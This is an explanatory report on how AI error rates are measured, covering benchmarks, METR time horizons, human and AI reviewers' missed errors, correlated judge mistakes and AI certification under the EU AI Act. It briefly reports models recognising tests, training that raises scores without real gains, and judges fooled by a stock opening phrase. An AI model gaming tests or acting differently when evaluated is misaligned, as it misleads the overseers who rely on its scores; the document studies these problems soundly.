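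A third fault of benchmarks is their limited range. A benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one if both score 100%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* concludes that a benchmark can compare only models that score in the middle of its range, and that models now pass through the middle very quickly. The top of the range matters most to someone measuring error rates. Distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 0.1% one takes thousands of hard problems with correct answer keys, and a benchmark may have only a few hundred problems.

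Finally, a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had, according to the company's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model that recognises a test may not act differently because of it, but its score is then weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

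### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has made the best-known attempt to put many tasks on one scale. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs AI models on the same tasks and works out how their success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is its 50% *time horizon*. METR's original study, in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In later measurements, the recent doubling time was closer to four months.

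A horizon of a week means that the model fails half of the time on test tasks that take people a week. People often misread it as meaning that the model can do a week of someone's job. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter, but a failure rate of one in five is still high for work that nobody checks. To show that a model fails on fewer than 1% of tasks of a given length, METR would need 299 successes in a row on different tasks of about that length, and long tasks are very expensive to create.

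The figures have also become less stable. In June 2026 METR published three incompatible time horizons for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In November it released an updated chart in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

METR's update to its time horizon plot added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

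The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's researchers considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results depend on human opinion, and the judges of the first task were METR's own staff, who have firm views about what makes an evaluation useful. But leaving such tasks out would have made the overall results too favourable.

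The split may arise from how developers improve models. They have models attempt huge numbers of tasks and reward success, which is easiest when a computer can do the scoring. Benchmarks rely on automatic scoring for the same reason, so they tend to cover the abilities that training improves most. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Test scores are most reliable for work that a computer could have checked anyway, which limits their use in deciding what to leave unchecked.

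### Test scores and ordinary work

Some companies now measure how often AI succeeds at their staff's real tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents working alone on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates varied a lot by type of work:

| Task at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
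|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The average success rate over such different tasks depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If a team gives its agents equal amounts of monitoring and code writing, they succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring rises to 80% of the work, the success rate rises to 68%, although the agents are no better at either task. Researchers presumably also learn which tasks to hand over to an agent, so some of OpenAI's reported improvement could come from people choosing tasks better.

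In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company figures of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap was predictable, because METR times people with general programming skills, and someone who already knows the particular software may be up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applies, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too long.

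That remainder is uncertain, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures himself to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability. The tasks that staff give to AI also aren't a random sample of their work. They may hand over the dull and easy ones, or the ones they are stuck on. Still, a small test at Epoch AI points the same way. Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard expected of an employee.

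Asking people how much AI helps them is quicker, but not very reliable. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Anthropic's own index of test results suggested that its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but METR warned that the index consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

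Timing how quickly people work has also become difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many programmers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, so the time a programmer spends on any one task is no longer clear.

### When a measure becomes a target

Test scores affect sales, investment and reputation, so developers have strong reasons to raise them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that once people know how they will be assessed, they start improving the measure instead of what it was supposed to track. In an extreme case, Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car's engine ran until the test ended.

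Gasser and colleagues argue that the problem is worse with AI. Volkswagen needed engineers who understood the test and decided to cheat, but an AI model in training can learn whatever raises its score without anyone intending it. The researchers therefore expect every fixed test to become less reliable over time, and see replacing it with a harder one as a temporary fix.

The claim that "nothing stands between evaluation and the model's adaptation" is too strong, because a test score changes a model only if the developer trains on the test or on similar tasks, or uses the score to choose between versions. Developers do all of these things, but a test that they have never seen and take only once influences the model much less. Even a secret test loses its value, though, if they can take it repeatedly and learn which changes help.

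They propose that evaluators use several separate measures that limit one another, rather than combining them into one score. For hiring software, these could be accuracy, equal selection rates across groups, and stability when the applicants change. Each test should have an expiry date, after which it is invalid unless somebody shows that it still works. A standing body should evaluate the tests themselves, looking for warning signs such as a sudden rush of near-perfect scores, good models that all score alike, or test gains without matching gains in practice. When a test fails, the body should find out why before ordering a new one.

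Because of the expiry dates, an error rate from this year's test isn't comparable with one from last year's. Evaluators can reduce the problem by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while, as weather stations do when they change thermometers. Using several measures also makes it easier for a developer to advertise whichever looks best. The biggest gap in the proposal is the standing body itself. Gasser and colleagues concede that no existing institution can do the job, and they leave the body's form to later research.

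A body like that would also need something to compare the tests with, and the random samples described earlier would suit this. If a system gets 2% of a benchmark wrong but checkers find errors in 10% of a sample of its real outputs, the benchmark is either out of date or testing the wrong things. Developers can't easily prepare for a sample drawn after the work is finished, other than by improving the work. They can still exploit the checkers' weaknesses, though. If checkers are easily impressed by confident writing, a system may become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

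### Who should own the tests

Developers have the most money and the easiest access to their own models, and their measurements are useful, especially when they are as detailed as OpenAI's task-by-task figures. But their measurements can't be the only ones, because developers sell the models and gain from good results, while also choosing the tasks, judging success and publishing the figures.

A non-profit evaluator such as METR doesn't sell the models it tests, but it may have to choose which ones to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that because its capacity is limited, it measures some models well after their release and skips others. The tests are also getting more expensive. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 to make, which shocked many academics in 2024. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound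 AI* describes that price as modest by later standards, now that just having people attempt the tasks for comparison is a major expense.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for access to unreleased models and internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to reveal that it had relied on the missing evidence. That is better than removing the evidence without disclosure, but readers still can't check the measurement themselves.

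Governments have longer-lasting budgets and are better placed to keep tests secret. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement institute, develops AI methods and guidance that companies can choose to adopt. The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, sometimes before their release, but relies on developers to give it access. Neither has a general power to make companies measure their systems' error rates or to keep systems that score badly off the market. Both answer to political leaders, whose priorities can change what the institutes test.

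Most of this work happens before a system is in use. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report which found that monitoring systems in use is much less developed and that people in the field don't share a vocabulary for it. NIST lists six things to monitor, including whether a system works, how people use it, its security and its wider effects.

The bank test suggests a way to divide the work. The bank builds the model, regulators set the test and the penalty, and the answers come from the market, so nobody controls all three. For AI, a public institute could own the secret test items and pay outsiders to look for mistakes in them. Non-profit evaluators could run competing tests, making it easier to notice when one test had drifted. The organization using the system, such as a bank, hospital or benefits agency, would have to supply the samples of real outputs, because it has the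 records and can contact the people affected.

Organizations that use AI systems won't always want to know how often those systems make mistakes. A benefits agency that has defended its software in court has little reason to look for thousands of wrongful refusals. Someone else would therefore have to choose the cases to check, and the agency would have to hand them all over, including any it would rather not discuss.

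## Human and AI reviewers: how many errors they catch

Whoever picks the cases to check, a reviewer still has to recognise the wrong answers. The reviewer may be a radiologist reading a scan, a bank employee assessing a recommendation, or another AI model. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show that people miss many errors once they have seen a machine's answer, and AI reviewers often make the same mistakes as the systems they check.

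*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's answer when they should have overruled it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research from aviation, medicine and the military that attributes this bias to how people divide their attention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A doctor makes an error of commission if she accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis, and an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing on the scan. People also ignore good advice, often after too many false alarms, so counting how often they agree with a machine doesn't show whether they trust it too much. To find that out, researchers have to give them some wrong advice and see whether they follow it.

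### Wrong advice on medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

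| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same scans without a suggestion, so harder scans may account for some of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions that the AI was simulated, so the figures may not apply to a real product.

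*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers gave 19 of 30 "unremarkable" ratings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced ones stayed at 19. Experience seems to protect readers from being misled by the AI, though one or two people can shift the result in groups this small.

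*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7% among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts followed the AI across an important 25% threshold in 67 of 560 estimates, changing a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. The 7% is much lower than the mammography figures but isn't comparable with them, because it is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to resist.

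### Doctors and language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, and some cite sources, which should make their mistakes easier to spot. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology doctors and an AI assistant called CORA. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone. After each one, the doctor saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

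In 48 cases the doctor had started with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Citations that should have helped the doctors catch an error may therefore have made it more convincing. But the numbers are small, and part of the difference could arise because doctors who already found CORA's answer plausible read its sources more generously.

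People trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. They worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors were offered the original suggestions and scored 84.9% on average. The other half were offered suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 points across all six cases, so if the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the flawed three by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

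### Overseeing biased hiring and lending advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist biased advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it, and trained AI models to predict the results. They then asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between the applicants in 12 pairs, and paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had done.

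Some of the professionals decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the professionals who saw the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed it as often as the others followed the fair model, so human oversight did not remove the model's bias. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

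The professionals may have recognised the bias but not wanted to resist it. Their pay depended on the applicants' performance, which the generic models predicted more accurately (about 91% compared with 84.5%). In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, recommends such guidance, along with continuous monitoring and data for decision-makers on their own performance. The experiment didn't test whether any of these measures would work.

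An experiment at the University of Washington had a similar result. Participants saw a simulated AI's recommendations and chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified but had names and affiliations that signalled race. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices tended to reflect the bias in the AI's recommendations.

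### The legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, lending and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties have not yet taken effect.

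Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set the share of errors that overseers must catch. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had much of what the article requires, since they knew about the model's bias and could override it with a click, but they still followed the model.

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't do the oversight these policies require. He thinks the policies do harm as a result, because a human sign-off makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and the software company avoid blame. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

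His argument depends on what the agency would have done without the oversight rule. Suppose an algorithm gets 10% of cases wrong and overseers catch 30% of those errors, leaving 7% of cases wrong. That is an improvement if the agency would otherwise have used the algorithm unsupervised. But if its staff had been deciding the cases with a 5% error rate, and the promise of oversight persuaded everyone to replace them with the algorithm, the public is worse off.

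One response is to design institutions on the assumption that overseers are unreliable, as the legal scholar Johann Laux proposed in 2023. He drew on democratic government, which has long assumed that officials may fail and has them justify their decisions or make them jointly with others. Green's own proposal is similar.

*Better together*, an article on fairness under the AI Act, defends human oversight on other grounds, including accountability and empathy. Someone who is refused a loan may benefit from a reviewer who listens to her and has to answer for the refusal, even if the reviewer catches few errors. This seems right for a case like the South African grant, where an official could have asked about the friend's money. But an agency whose overseers never speak to applicants can't rely on this defense. And if an agency claims that oversight makes its system safer, Green's demand for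 evidence still applies.

### What helps people notice errors

Having reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, but it doesn't always raise the overall score. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the last two scores could have been due to chance, though doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored 87% by itself, so almost anything that made the doctors follow it would have helped them. Deciding first should matter most when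 the AI is wrong, but the researchers didn't plant any errors in its answers.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctors' initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctors went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. To keep the two opinions separate, the software has to hide each one until both are finished.

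The evidence on time and authority is more limited. In the pathology study, time pressure didn't change how often experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but it made their estimates less accurate when they switched. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested that people resist automation bias better when they feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment didn't test this. The European interviews suggest that permission to override a machine isn't enough if a reviewer thinks overriding it will hurt her employer.

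Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. As an AI system improves, its overseers could therefore become worse at catching the errors that remain. In later experiments, short sessions with many targets and full feedback made people more alert afterwards. Planting errors among real outputs might also make reviewers more alert, and would measure how many errors they miss. However, these experiments were laboratory searches for objects, and finding a flaw in a long report is a different task.

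Explanations from the AI help reviewers less dependably. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance on the AI, but reduce it when they make checking the answer much easier than solving the problem. By that reasoning, a link to the relevant line of a bank statement would help a loan officer more than a paragraph about why the applicant is risky.

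Other AI models can also warn people about possible errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's suggestions for six cases, three with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each suggestion, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three other models' ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which part of the warning helped, and the traffic light is only useful if the other models detect the error.

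### AI models as judges

Developers now often use one AI model to grade another's output, because a model can grade thousands of answers cheaply. In an early test in 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and human experts choose the better of two chatbot answers to general questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

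AI judges and human experts agree less often in specialised fields. Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2025 that they preferred the same answer 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, where guessing would give about 50%. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which also suggests that AI judges struggle where there is no clear answer key. Even high agreement doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, since the experts may also have chosen the wrong answer.

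AI judges also have biases. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models scored their own text higher than other text that people considered equally good, and that models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more. Confident wording can also mislead AI judges. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues asked models whether replies matched a known correct answer. The models often accepted replies that contained only an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" and no answer. The researchers trained a judge to resist such tricks, but someone has to discover a trick before a judge can be trained to resist it.

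Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show that a judge can distort results even if it doesn't favour any style. They used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions to mark other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as right when it had made the same mistake, and a right answer as wrong when only the judge was mistaken. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. A reliable answer key would prevent this, but most outputs that need checking don't have one.

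### How much a second checker adds

Shared mistakes also limit what an organisation gains from adding another checker. Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of the wrong outputs. If their misses are independent, both will miss p² of them. If the misses have a correlation of r, both will miss

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The most that two such checkers can miss together is p, when they miss exactly the same errors. That is p(1 − p) more than if they were independent, and r is the fraction of this extra amount that occurs. If each checker misses 10% of errors, the results are:

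| Correlation r | Errors that both miss | Out of 10,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 325 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 550 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 |

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second has a 55% chance of missing an error that got past the first, so 5.5% of all errors go undetected. A worse second checker can be the better choice if its misses are independent of the first's. One that misses 40% of errors would leave only 4% undetected.

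Kim and colleagues studied hundreds of models and measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages differ from r, which depends on how often two models fail on the same questions. An AI judge that relies on its own answers will approve another model's error if it makes the same one. If the judge gets half of the other model's wrong answers wrong too, and picks the same wrong option 60% of the time, it will approve 30% of that model's errors.

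When two models both got a question wrong, they tended to give the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check one leading model with another. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they had no publicly stated link.

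The correlation also affects people who apply to several organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with fewer than 1% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates, but the result suggests that trying another employer is less of a safeguard if both use AI.

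*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether models can correct each other by voting. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

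At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine-tenths of those the majority got wrong. A lawyer who reviewed every question on which the models disagreed would therefore see almost all of the majority's errors. The amount of work this would save depends on how often the models disagree when the majority is right.

### People in every case or only at the end

In *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, a paper about the decline of the keyboard, Hua (2026) describes two ways organisations could handle the checking of AI output. One is to make it a recognised profession, with status and pay, in which people spend more time judging AI output than producing their own and make the final decisions. The other is to automate it. For example, one model could write a doctor's notes, a second could check the facts, and a third could check compliance with policy. People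 would see only the cases that the models flagged or handled with low confidence.

Hua prefers the first arrangement but thinks ordinary business logic leads to the second, because organisations usually automate their bottlenecks. Laws and professional liability could slow this down, since a surgeon remains liable for a bad decision even if the software is usually accurate. Both arrangements already exist in part. Hua describes doctors who spend extra time after appointments checking AI-written notes, while the software company that He and colleagues studied moved towards automation, with AI doing more of the review and people reviewing a smaller share of changes.

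In many experiments, a person and an AI system together do no better than the AI system alone, which weakens the argument for having a person check every case. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 doctors on written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. In the dermatology study, CORA was right on roughly 88% of the 192 questions that three doctors had rated, while doctors using it scored 82.6% across all the questions.

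Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in 2024 when they combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. These experiments may underrate people, because a written case already contains the relevant facts, whereas a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or examine her again.

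The main weakness of the automated arrangement is that people never see an error that all the models miss. To find out how common such errors are, an organisation would have to give experts a random sample of the outputs that no model had flagged. If the experts found very few errors, even after the models changed, that would favour automation. Regularly finding serious errors would favour keeping a human reviewer on every case, provided those reviewers could also catch the errors at normal working speed.

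The most direct test would compare people alone, AI checkers alone, and people with warnings from AI checkers on the same real cases, including some with planted errors. It would have to measure false alarms and working time as well as missed errors. The traffic-light trial compared doctors who had warnings with doctors who didn't, so it can't show whether the doctors caught anything the three models would have missed.

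## Standards, certification and accreditation

People who rely on an AI system can rarely run the experiments needed to measure how many of its mistakes get past its reviewers. Buyers of electrical goods similarly can't tell by looking at an extension cord whether it will overheat. They rely on a safety mark, which depends on several organisations checking one another's work. Governments and standards bodies are now building a similar system for AI, but so far its certificates mostly cover how a company manages AI and provide little evidence about whether the AI's outputs are right.

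### How an extension cord gets its mark

In 1893 William Merrill, an electrical engineer, went to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair for fire insurers. The next year he used insurers' money to open a small laboratory that tested electrical materials and later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The insurers had good reason to want honest testing because they paid for fire damage.

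An extension cord now goes through four stages of checking. First, a committee of manufacturers, testing engineers, safety officials and users drafts a standard, which specifies things like how hot the cord may get and how hard a pull the plug must survive. Members comment on the drafts, respond to objections and vote. In American safety standards, no interest group should normally hold more than a third of the seats. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approves a draft if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

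The manufacturer then sends samples of the cord to a certifier such as UL, which runs current through them and measures the heat. If they pass, the manufacturer can use the certifier's mark, and inspectors visit the factory from time to time to check that it still makes the same cord.

An accreditation body checks a certifier by reading its files, watching its engineers at work and looking for conflicts of interest. No higher body checks the accreditation bodies, but they send teams to evaluate one another so that countries can accept each other's certificates.

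This works well for cords because cords from the same production line are much alike, and a faulty one gets hot when tested. But an AI system's outputs differ from case to case, and its developer may replace the model every month.

### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor its systems and correct what goes wrong. A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. This is useful because, according to Legara, auditors still vary in how much they know about machine learning and bias.

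ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, so a company can be certified and still make many wrong decisions. Suppose a lender uses a model to decide 200,000 loan applications a year. It limits itself to 3% wrong decisions, rechecks a sample every month and finds that 2.5% are wrong. It records the results and answers complaints on time. An auditor could find all of this in order, and the lender would keep its certificate while getting 5,000 decisions a year wrong. The lender could even have set its limit at 10%. An applicant who received a wrong decision could infer from the certificate only that somebody at the lender should be looking for such mistakes. The lender can also choose which parts of its business the certificate covers.

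Laboratory accreditation gets closer to the outputs. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory has to show that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty in its measurements and, where possible, compare its results with other laboratories'. A common way to do this is a *proficiency test*, in which an organiser sends many laboratories the same material and scores each result:

z = (x − X) / s

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and s is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction is a failure. If a water sample contains 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre and s is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 10.6 scores 1.2 and passes. One that reports 11.8 scores 3.6 and fails, however tidy its paperwork is.

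An organiser could test AI evaluators in the same way, by giving them a model with a planted flaw and seeing which of them find it. But a proficiency test needs an accepted value, which exists for the amount of lead in a water sample but not for many matters of judgement. Accreditation would apply to the laboratory, not to the AI system. An accredited laboratory might correctly report that a model scores 94% on a test that has little to do with the buyer's needs.

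### How the EU AI Act uses standards

In the European Union, following certain standards has a legal effect. EU legislators write broad requirements and leave the technical details to standards organisations. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a minimum. The provider must state the system's level of accuracy in the instructions.

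The European Commission described the procedure for *harmonised standards* in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard from recognised organisations such as CEN and CENELEC, reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities presume it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can comply in some other way, but it has to show that it does.

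A high-risk system's use determines who checks it before it goes on the market. A *notified body* is a certifier that a government has approved to do these checks.

| High-risk system | Who checks it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
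| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Usually a notified body, under the rules for that product | 2 August 2028 |

Most providers will therefore assess themselves. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that non-compliance can bring a fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. This gives providers a reason to assess their systems properly, but an authority has to discover the problem before it can fine them. Draft guidelines from the Commission would stop manufacturers from using self-assessment to escape the high-risk category, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

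An agency that checks grant applications with AI, as in the South African case, would probably be using a high-risk system under these rules. But the Act doesn't cover simple software that only follows rules written by people, so a program that just compares deposits with a threshold might not be covered at all.

### One standard after three years

The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline and a revised August 2025 one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Smith, in a newsletter on AI standards, blames the complexity of the work, limited resources, a tight timetable and the need for agreement within one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing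 international work.

The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, but concluded that the standard's concept of risk and overall objective were too different from the Act's. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a lender no presumption of conformity with the Act.

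In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. If national members supported a draft at the public comment stage, called the enquiry, the committee could skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. The organisations also planned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

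EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to emerge. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal vote that closed in June 2026, so the committee apparently did not use the shortcut for this one. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers that follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, but not with the requirements on accuracy, data or human oversight.

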